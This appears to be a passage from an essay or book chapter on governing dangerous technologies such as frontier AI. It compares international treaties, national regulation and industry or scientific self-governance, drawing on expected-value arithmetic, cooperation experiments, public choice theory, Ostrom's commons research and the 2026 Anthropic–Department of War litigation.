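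Shaffer (2017) admires Komesar's method but describes its weaknesses in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*. Komesar compares markets, politics and courts as broad types. He says little about regulatory agencies or the different forms of private governance, though much of the disagreement over high-stakes technology is about these. His analysis can also be too static, because giving authority to one institution provokes reactions from the others. And it requires so much evidence that people who have to decide soon may be unable to use it.

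Because usable evidence was lacking, the legal theorist Adrian Vermeule recommended one simple rule for all cases, that judges should stick to the text of a law and leave ambiguities to other institutions. Shaffer would rather keep comparing institutions, with better studies of how they behave in practice. The magnitude argument makes most sense as a rule like Vermeule's. "If the harm is big enough, go international" spares people a comparison they may have no time to make. It would be a good rule if international bodies usually handled the largest dangers best, which has to be shown from their record.

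### A formula for the comparison

For a danger to human life, the efficacy view comes down to one line of arithmetic:

**lives saved = p × H × q × r − the harm that the institution itself causes**

Here p is the chance of the disaster if nobody acts, and H is the number of people it would kill. The chance that an institution is set up and lasts is q, and r is the share of the risk it then removes. In a made-up example, p is 1% and H is 1 billion, so the expected loss without an institution is 10 million lives.

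| | Treaty | Self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it comes into being and holds (q) | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the risk it then removes (r) | 80% | 15% |
| Share removed in expectation (q × r) | 8% | 13.5% |
| Expected lives saved if H is 1 billion | 0.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Expected lives saved if H is 10 billion | 8 million | 13.5 million |

The treaty would be far more effective if it existed, but self-governance saves more lives in expectation. Multiplying H by ten multiplies both results by ten, so their order stays the same. Ten billion is more than the number of people now alive, but H could include people not yet born. Changing p also scales both results equally. The order depends on q and r because only they differ between the two columns.

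Nobody can measure q for a treaty that doesn't exist, but the comparison needs less precision than the table suggests. With r at 80%, the treaty does better than self-governance once q passes about 17%. Judging whether a treaty's chances are above or below that threshold is easier than estimating them exactly.

The last term in the formula can turn a net benefit into a net loss. A world body with sole control of a dangerous technology might mishandle it, or a government might seize the body and use it against others. If the treaty body added a 0.1% chance of an equally large catastrophe, it would cause 1 million expected deaths and prevent 800,000, for a net loss of 200,000 lives.

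In that calculation, the 0.1% is an overall figure that already allows for the 90% chance that the treaty fails. If the danger were 0.1% only once the body was running, the expected deaths would be a tenth as many, 100,000, and the treaty would still save 700,000 lives on balance. Once it existed, the body would remove 0.8 percentage points of risk, so it would do net harm only if it added more than that. Self-governance needs the same scrutiny, because a code can do harm if it reassures the public and companies then go ahead with projects they would otherwise have dropped.

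Governments and companies can also pursue both a treaty and self-governance. If the two work independently, the treaty leaves 92% of the risk and self-governance leaves 86.5% of that, or 79.6% of the original. Together they remove 20.4% of the risk, saving about 2 million expected lives. This is more than either would save alone, which is a good reason to be wary of treating them as competing options.

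But the treaty and the code may well not be independent. Companies might put off their own code until they see what a treaty requires. If that cut the code's q from 90% to 30%, the two together would remove only 12.1% of the risk, less than the code would have removed alone. A working code could also make the treaty more likely by giving negotiators a tested set of rules to copy.

Counting lives is one standard for comparing institutions. Cole lists several others, such as how well each institution treats the worst-off, and asks only that people be clear about which they are using. Someone who thinks everyone exposed to a risk should have a say in it could reasonably prefer a treaty that saves somewhat fewer lives.

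### How the size of the harm comes back in

The formula leaves out money. A bigger disaster can justify a more expensive institution, but only if that institution removes more risk than the cheaper one. If the treaty's q rose to 20%, it would save 1.6 million expected lives, 250,000 more than self-governance. If it also cost $20 billion more, each additional life would cost $80,000, which is cheap by the standards of most safety regulation.

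Size can also change r. Industry codes often improve because members study accidents and tighten their rules, which doesn't work if the first accident is irreversible. Say two-thirds of the code's 15% depends on this learning. Against an irreversible disaster, r falls to 5% and the code saves 450,000 expected lives, which now puts it behind the treaty's 800,000. Treaties that depend on learning from accidents lose effectiveness too, but a treaty can avoid this by stopping people from starting a dangerous project.

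A single r can hide differences in how well an institution handles different threats. A code might prevent most careless mistakes by companies but do nothing about a secret government programme. If nearly all the expected deaths come from the worst outcome, an institution's success with everyday accidents is weak evidence of its value. People who stress magnitude are right to ask how each institution would perform against the worst case.

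The prospect of a huge loss may also make governments more willing to cooperate, which would raise q.

### An experiment on cooperation and disaster

Scott Barrett, the economist who classified global public goods, and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in a laboratory experiment for *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. The researchers had climate change in mind but didn't mention it to the students.

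Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15 from a stake of €31. Before deciding, players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. Each group played once for real, after practice rounds with other people.

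If everyone gave 15 chips and the group reached 150, each player finished with €32.50, about twice the €16 each had if nobody gave anything.

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied what the players knew. In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and in others the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. A computerised spinning wheel determined the actual value after everyone had contributed. Ten groups played under each set of conditions.

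| What players did not know | Average contribution per group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (150 chips, €15 loss) | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 chips | All 10 groups avoided it |
| The threshold | 77.2 chips | 9 groups were certain to suffer it, and 1 had a 93% chance |
| Both | 79.9 chips | 7 groups were certain to suffer it, and 3 had chances of 80% to 91% |

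Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no damage to cooperation, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. (The four groups that had some chance of escaping were all unlucky with the wheel.)

The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each. A player who holds back five expensive chips saves a little under €5 but loses €15, so it pays to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who buys the chip pays €1 and gains €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return. The ten players together would gain €2, but each would rather somebody else paid.

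Players were also far more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold, with 98% giving at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more, nearly 16 chips each on average, but gave fewer than 8, and 82% fell short of their pledge. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

The experiment varied uncertainty about the size of the loss but kept the average at €15 in every treatment, so it can't show whether the size of a disaster affects cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up with 500 students, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), kept the loss at €15 and narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. Their theory predicted that cooperation would break down once the range was wider than 15.8 chips. With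 a range of 10 chips (145 to 155), four out of ten groups made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20 (140 to 160), every group suffered the loss.

The 15.8 is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, the price of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 its buyer gets back. In theory, therefore, a bigger loss lets people cooperate under more uncertainty. To cooperate when the range is 100 chips, each player would need to face a loss of €95, about three times the whole stake. Barrett writes more generally in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". This is the best theoretical reason to think a very large H could raise q, but neither experiment tested it, because both kept the average loss at €15.

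Even a severe and likely loss doesn't guarantee cooperation, because contributing nothing can also be a stable outcome. A player who expects the others to give nothing has no reason to contribute, since no one can reach the threshold alone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier game of this type by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which only about half of the groups reached their target even though those that missed it had a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money.

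In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) made the game more realistic by letting groups of six play for ten rounds, so that players could see whether others kept their word. Some groups knew they needed $120 in total. For the others, the requirement was a random amount between $0 and $240. Judged against a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups with the known requirement would have succeeded, compared with 30% of the groups with the random one.

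Part of the gap comes from using $120 as the benchmark rather than from a failure to cooperate. Under that much uncertainty, the best plan for a perfectly cooperative group was to contribute about $107, which would also have missed $120. The uncertain groups contributed $101 on average, so they cooperated rather well.

Other groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. When it narrowed to $108 to $132, 70% of groups would have reached $120. With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement over 30% could be chance. With a vaguer warning, which left a range of $84 to $156, the figure was only 40%.

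Students playing for a few euros are only a rough model of governments. Every player had the same amount at stake and took the same loss, while a government may hope that a rival will suffer more than it does. Players also knew that a threshold existed, whereas AI experts disagree about whether there is a level of capability beyond which people would lose control, let alone where it lies. Lawmakers can set a legal limit, as the European Union did at 10²⁵ operations, but that does not make the danger begin there. A government that doubts the limit has a reason to go a little past it. On this evidence, research that located the danger more precisely might improve a treaty's chances more than further warnings about its severity.

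### Can political effort raise the odds?

The strongest reply to the efficacy view is that q, the chance of success, depends partly on how hard people try, so a low estimate can be self-fulfilling. If every government gives a treaty a 10% chance and decides not to bother, the real chance will be close to zero. Few treaties would exist if people had backed only those that already looked likely to succeed.

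The formula partly supports this reply. In the example, each percentage point added to the treaty's q saves another 80,000 lives in expectation, while each point added to self-governance's q saves 15,000. Self-governance's q can also rise by only ten more points. A diplomat who could raise either q by the same amount should therefore work on the treaty, even though it currently saves fewer lives in expectation. At a q of 50%, the treaty would save 4 million lives in expectation.

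Barrett and Dannenberg's research supports the idea that negotiators can make cooperation more likely. In a 2012 paper, they recommend designing treaties so that each country gains by joining when others join. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol worked this way. So did the technology standards in MARPOL, a treaty that limits the oil released by tankers, because the value of adopting such a standard grows as more countries adopt it. Neither method depends on knowing exactly where a disaster would begin.

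Communication can also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the rules required poor players to contribute heavily in the early rounds and rich players to contribute nothing. When players could then announce what they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups avoided disaster much more often. But everyone in that game knew the threshold for avoiding disaster.

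People who favour self-governance can answer that r isn't fixed either. Raising the code's r from 15% to 16% would save another 90,000 expected lives, slightly more than a one-point rise in the treaty's q would save. The choice then depends on which figure is easier to raise, and how soon. A company might add an outside audit within months, whereas a treaty can take years to negotiate.

Efforts to raise q can also lower r. Suppose negotiators won over reluctant governments by dropping inspections from the treaty, raising q from 10% to 40% but lowering r from 80% to 20%. The treaty would be four times as likely to come into force and hold, but the expected reduction in risk would stay at 8%.

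## The case against relying on states

Even after governments adopt a law or treaty, it may remove little of the danger or do harm of its own. Critics of state control give several reasons to expect this: officials know less than the people they regulate, they write rules slowly, interest groups sway them, and their own governments often want the dangerous technology.

### Officials know less than developers

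The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about knowledge against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it to a planning office. Prices handle it better. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

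Later writers applied the argument to technology. An engineer who has spent a year on an AI model knows which tests it nearly failed and which safeguards users have learned to evade. A regulator may get a summary months later from a company with reasons to leave things out. Adam Thierer is an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he points out that officials can't define a risk before they define the harm, and that even experts disagree about which harms matter most. He also warns that strict rules stop people from learning by trial and error.

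The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can know too little about the technology it oversees. Boeing made an automatic flight-control system much more powerful late in the aircraft's development. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and key officials at the agency did not know about the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

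But Boeing had the knowledge that the regulator lacked, and the aircraft still crashed. A company can know about a danger without having a reason to prevent it. Hayek's mechanism works for costs that somebody pays, but the price of an AI subscription does not include the risk to people who never bought one. Hayek acknowledged such externalities in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that prices cannot deal with factory smoke or the effects of deforestation, and that society needs some substitute for prices in these cases.

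Developers' own knowledge is also limited. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo in which two founders of OpenAI warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A regulator that lacks knowledge can require the developer to demonstrate that a product is safe. Thierer opposes this as a general rule because it would make new AI systems unlawful by default and block many useful ones. That objection does not depend on what regulators know, however, and a regulator can require such a demonstration without knowing how to build the product. The knowledge argument is most convincing against detailed rules for how engineers should do their work.

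### Rules arrive late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is closely associated with the term **pacing problem**, from the title of a 2011 book he edited with two colleagues. The problem is that technology changes faster and faster, while legislatures, agencies and courts work at their old speed or slow down. A legislature often acts after a crisis and then leaves the subject alone for years. An agency has to consult the public and defend its rules in court. By the time a rule takes effect, the technology it describes may have changed.

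Computing thresholds show how this happens. In October 2026, David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would class a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure the European Union already uses. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

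His argument holds if computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $40 million when the law passes, and the cost halves every two years. The same run would cost $10 million after four years and $1.25 million after ten, so a small startup would face rules that legislators meant for large companies. A fixed threshold can also become too lenient. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the rules would not cover that model.

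Companies can agree on something sooner than Congress can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for oversight on 12 September 2026. The voluntary accord at the White House followed 17 days later, while VandeHei and Allen found no new laws after eleven weeks. But eleven weeks is very little time for a legislature, and an accord without penalties is much easier to sign than a law is to pass.

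Lawmakers can reduce the delay. They can let an agency revise a threshold every year, or impose a general duty such as reasonable care, which courts have applied to one new technology after another. They can also slow the technology down, as Amodei's plan for legislation would by requiring a wait before one model helps to build the next. The pacing problem is therefore a strong objection to writing technical numbers into a statute, but a weaker objection to having a statute at all.

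### Whose interests the rules serve

**Public choice theory** explains politics by assuming that voters, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests, much as people do in markets. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little to gain or lose.

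Suppose a rule gives five companies $100 million each by keeping out competitors, and costs 100 million customers $10 each. The companies gain $500 million and the customers lose $1 billion. Each company has a reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, while no customer will spend more than $10 to oppose it, and most won't hear about it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which mainly benefits them. American aviation is a common example. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start major scheduled airlines, and it approved none.

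Sacks made the same charge, regulatory capture, against the plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as calling its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and four times the revenue of a startup with sales of $5 million.

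The mechanism Sacks describes is real, but a size exemption would remove much of the problem. He had said in October that some rules might suit true frontier companies. The drawback of an exemption is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that people can download and modify until few safeguards are left.

Public choice theory also applies to the opponents of regulation. Companies often lobby to prevent rules, and a regulator they persuade to do nothing serves their interests just as well. Sacks made his career partly as an investor in technology companies. Such motives are a reason to examine a proposal carefully, but they can't show whether it would reduce the danger, because a rule can protect the public and also benefit the company that proposed it.

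In September, Sacks offered Amodei an alternative, which Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, summarises as telling the labs to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier and need nobody's permission. This approach is vulnerable to free riding. Amodei replied in the November plan that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

### Governments want the technology too

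A government that orders a company to stop a dangerous project gives up some tax revenue and perhaps some prestige. When it stops a project of its own, it may believe it is giving an enemy an advantage. It can also classify the evidence about its own project and judge its own compliance. The Soviet Union, for instance, signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a huge scale.

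Governments were spending heavily on AI well before the current boom. Thierer reports that US agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, 209% more than in 2018. In March 2023, the same month that an open letter asked AI labs to pause for six months, the British government published an AI plan "to turbocharge growth". It had recently promised £900 million for computing facilities, including a supercomputer able to run large AI models. Any spending on secret programmes would be additional.

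A government may also object when a developer tries to restrict what its armed forces do. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6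 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Yet Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months during the transition. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* found this hard to reconcile with the ban.

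Two lawsuits followed because the department had relied on two different laws. They produced opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The government-wide measures and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains |
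| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The government had punished the company for protected speech | The department had enough evidence of a security risk, and weighing such risks was the Secretary's job |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) said of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position.

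The judges in Washington were more concerned about the product. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both joined the September majority, which held, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the supply-chain law or the Constitution (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

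Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

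The government has a serious argument. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, and voters can change the people who write the law but not the people who run Anthropic. A military commander also has reason to worry about a supplier that might object to an operation. These concerns explain why the department might choose another supplier, but they don't so easily explain the wider punishment. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a law it rarely invokes.

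In this case, the state used its power to loosen a developer's limits, which is the opposite of what supporters of regulation expect. But the limits concerned weapons and surveillance, so the case is weak evidence of how the same government would handle an AI system that was escaping human control. The case also complicates the argument about pace, since only ten days passed between Hegseth's demand and the removal order. Governments can act very fast when they skip consultation, but consultation protects people from arbitrary decisions.

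### Thierer's case against global control

Thierer's study is one of the fullest arguments against putting AI under a world regulator. He considers how practical global controls are and whether they could create bigger dangers than the ones they address. He concludes that they are "both unwise and unlikely to work".

Thierer thinks international controls are unlikely to work, mainly because powerful states will not agree to them. Russia said it would not comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel also opposed one. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines, a much simpler technology. Even if states sign an agreement, it may not be enforced. Russia and China can each veto action in the UN Security Council. In early 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency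 (IAEA) reported that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing from a site in Libya, and Thierer expects software to be harder to track.

The number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. Thierer gives international efforts some credit, but says nobody can separate their effect from that of the enormous cost of building them. Software is cheap to copy, so cost would not limit its spread in the same way.

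Thierer calls global control unwise because it could block useful research and create new dangers. The same research can produce a military exoskeleton and one that helps a paralysed person walk, so a broad ban meant to stop the first would also stop the second. A country that gave up military AI might become vulnerable to one that cheated. Thierer calls this **risk substitution**, meaning trading one danger for another. Enforcement can be dangerous too. He discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. It delayed Iran for a while but also infected systems elsewhere, and Thierer fears that such sabotage could escalate into wider conflict.

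Thierer still thinks treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI and can shape norms even when nobody enforces them. In February 2023, for instance, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. The text left governments plenty of room for interpretation but committed them to keep talking. Thierer thinks continued talks matter more than they might seem to, and compares them to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He also favours small coalitions of countries, narrow export controls against clearly hostile states, and international bodies that write standards and perhaps certify developers who follow them.

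Some of Thierer's argument fits awkwardly with his conclusion. He offers the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models and describes them as quasi-autonomous nongovernmental organisations, but states created both by treaty, and the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. He therefore objects to a world regulator with broad powers to forbid, but accepts many other kinds of institution.

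His argument about computing power is also dated. He cites the view that data and computing are readily accessible, which is still true for small models. But training frontier AI takes large numbers of advanced chips, a choke point he largely overlooks. The political objection has held up better, because a choke point is of little use if the governments that control it don't want to act together.

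Thierer ends with a warning about failed predictions. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened, which shows that Russell was too confident. But surviving once doesn't show how large the risk was, since someone who plays Russian roulette once will usually survive too.

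### An authority that nobody could escape

Stopping a dangerous technology everywhere would require an authority that could see what people were doing in every country and overrule their governments. The same powers would be useful to a tyrant. People living under a national dictatorship can sometimes flee, and other countries can shelter them, broadcast to them or fight the regime. Under a world dictatorship, there would be no other countries to take them in or help them.

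Bostrom concedes much of this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He writes that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A world government would also be more remote from ordinary people than a national one, and might drift further from what they want. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these risks, so Thierer overstates his position in reading him as saying that the sacrifice is worth it to save humanity.

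The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world state could last far longer than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Those regimes ended in two main ways. Some lost wars, as Nazi Germany did. In others, new leaders turned away from the old system, as happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Freer countries contributed to both endings, because they supplied the armies that won the wars and showed people that another system produced better lives. A totalitarian world state would face no foreign armies, and its people would have no freer countries to compare it with.

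Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a state will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses. Taken at face value, they imply that moving from today's outlook to a single world state would raise the risk by 20 percentage points. If that outcome were as bad as extinction, the world state would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 20 points to be worth creating.

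Most proposals for international control are far more modest than a world state. An inspectorate that visits a few hundred large data centres doesn't need to watch anyone's home, and it has no army. Bostrom also suggests safeguards for stronger systems of control, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use and giving officials only the information each decision requires. How much power an authority needs depends on the technology. If causing a catastrophe requires rare machines, controlling those machines may be enough. If anyone could cause one with household materials, as in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear bombs, only very intrusive surveillance would work, and Caplan's worry becomes much more serious.

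### Which objections apply only to international bodies

The gap in knowledge affects everyone outside the laboratory, including national regulators, insurers and even a company's own directors. Slow rule-making and lobbying affect every government. Anyone who finds these objections decisive should therefore oppose national laws too, as some critics do. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and a colleague, attacks an American bill to ban superintelligence.

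These problems are often worse in international bodies. Inspectors may face military secrecy as well as trade secrets, and changing a treaty can require the consent of many governments. Negotiators can design a treaty to be easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a large majority of members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all members without new ratification. Lobbying could be harder, because a company would have to win over many governments, or easier, if one powerful member dominates the body.

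Governments develop these technologies themselves, which is mainly a reason not to leave each state to police itself. It partly supports international inspection, because a national regulator is unlikely to stop its own government from running a weapons programme that it hides from its citizens. American courts heard Anthropic's case against the US government, and one ruled in the company's favour. A developer would have no such protection in a country without independent courts, or under a world authority that answered to nobody.

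Two objections apply only to international control. The first is that a state can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from it, whereas a company cannot opt out of national law while it operates in the country. The state that others most want to restrain may be the one that leaves, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The second objection is that a worldwide authority could become a tyranny and leave people with no other country to escape to. These objections apply to different kinds of institution, because a body that its members can leave is not an inescapable tyranny.

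## The case for self-governance by scientists and industries

Even if states govern dangerous technologies badly, scientists and companies may not do better. Advocates of self-governance have to explain why people would restrain themselves when no government makes them. The best-developed explanation comes from research on pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals.

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a "tragedy of the commons" on a pasture open to everyone. Suppose 50 herders share the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a fiftieth of the damage, $3, so adding the cow is profitable. But if all 50 herders add a cow, each gains $100, bears $150 of damage and ends up $50 worse off. Hardin thought that only government control or private ownership could prevent this. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting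 the Commons*, accepted that such tragedies happen but pointed out that people had been organising themselves to avoid them for thousands of years.

### How people govern what they share

Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, compared communities that had kept a shared resource productive with others that had ruined one. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let each farmer send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom set out eight design principles that the successful cases tended to share:

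1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise strangers take whatever the members save.
2. The rules fit local conditions. A limit based on winter hay suits a mountain village and would be useless for a fishery.
3. Most of the people whom the rules bind can help to change them.
4. The monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences, so that one lapse in a bad year doesn't drive a member out.
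6. Members can settle disputes cheaply. Farmers around Valencia in Spain take quarrels over water to a court of fellow farmers, which meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral.
7. The government lets users make their own rules. If officials overturn those rules on request, every offender will appeal to them.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own part and belong to bigger groups that handle shared problems.

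The principles work because most people will follow a rule if they believe others do. Suppose the 50 herders have agreed to add no cows, but one secretly adds a cow. He gains $97 in the first year. If the others find out and do the same, he loses $50 in each later year, so he has lost money overall by the end of the third year. Monitoring deters cheats and also reassures everyone else that others are following the rule too.

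Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. Later research has largely confirmed Ostrom's design principles, according to Berge and van Laerhoven's *Governing the commons for two decades* (2011). But self-governance "works in some contexts and fails in others", as Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* puts it, so past successes alone can't show whether it suits a particular technology.

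Polycentric governance applies the eighth principle more widely. In her early research on American police forces, Ostrom found that small departments did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but crime laboratories worked better when many departments shared one. Since no single size suited every task, she saw advantages in having many decision-making centres with overlapping territories. Communities can also try different rules and copy the ones that work, which is harder under a single authority.

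### How large buyers impose rules on everyone

Stephen Maurer is a lawyer who has helped biologists and DNA manufacturers write rules for themselves. In *Self-Governance in Science*, Maurer (2017) admires Ostrom's work but finds its lessons obscure for modern readers, because nearly all her cases were preindustrial and relied on customs that vanished long ago. This is a little unfair, since Ostrom also studied contemporary farmers in Nepal. Still, companies on different continents lack the ties of a village, and Maurer argues that economic power could replace them.

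In the nineteenth century, American fire insurers couldn't tell which factories took precautions, so they drafted fire codes and hired inspectors. This eventually led to an independent testing body, Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers didn't have to use it, but Maurer reports that those who refused regularly lost market share. Governments wrote its standards into law decades later.

Large companies can also set standards for their suppliers. After reports in the 1980s that tuna boats were killing dolphins, StarKist, the world's largest tuna processor, developed a standard with an environmental group and announced that it would buy only tuna that met the standard. Two competitors quickly followed. The three companies sold 84% of America's canned tuna, and suppliers found it cheaper to follow the stricter standard everywhere than to run separate operations. By 2007 fishing killed about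 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000. American diplomacy and legislation helped, but the industry doesn't seem to have changed its practices after the World Trade Organization ruled against the official American standard in 2012.

Buyers can impose a standard on every supplier without all agreeing to it. Suppose customers buy 50 million cans a year, and a supplier must sell 10 million to cover its fixed costs. Once buyers of more than 40 million cans, or 80% of the market, insist on a standard, the remaining buyers don't buy enough to keep a non-compliant supplier in business. If a supplier could survive on 500,000 cans, buyers of more than 99% of the market would have to agree. This helps to explain the mixed results of private forestry standards in the United States. Home-improvement chains imposed them on large timber companies, while homebuilders kept buying the cheapest wood from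 small landowners.

The threat of losing customers cannot restrain a secret military weapons programme, because such a programme does not need customers.

Critics also doubt that firms will keep their promises. Maurer draws on the economist Carl Shapiro's analysis of firms that earn extra profit from a reputation for high standards. If that reputation brings in an extra $1 million a year, it is worth about $10 million today at a 10% discount rate. The firm would do better to stay honest if it could make $6 million by cheating before anyone noticed, but it would cheat if it could make $15 million. The risk is smaller if the enforcer also suffers from a breach, as StarKist would if newspapers found dolphins in its nets. But a firm could skimp for decades on precautions against a disaster that might happen once in a century without anything going visibly wrong.

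### What journals can withhold

Scientists seldom depend on one big customer, but they need somewhere to publish. Maurer draws a more hopeful lesson from Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy about nuclear fission than Nick Bostrom does.

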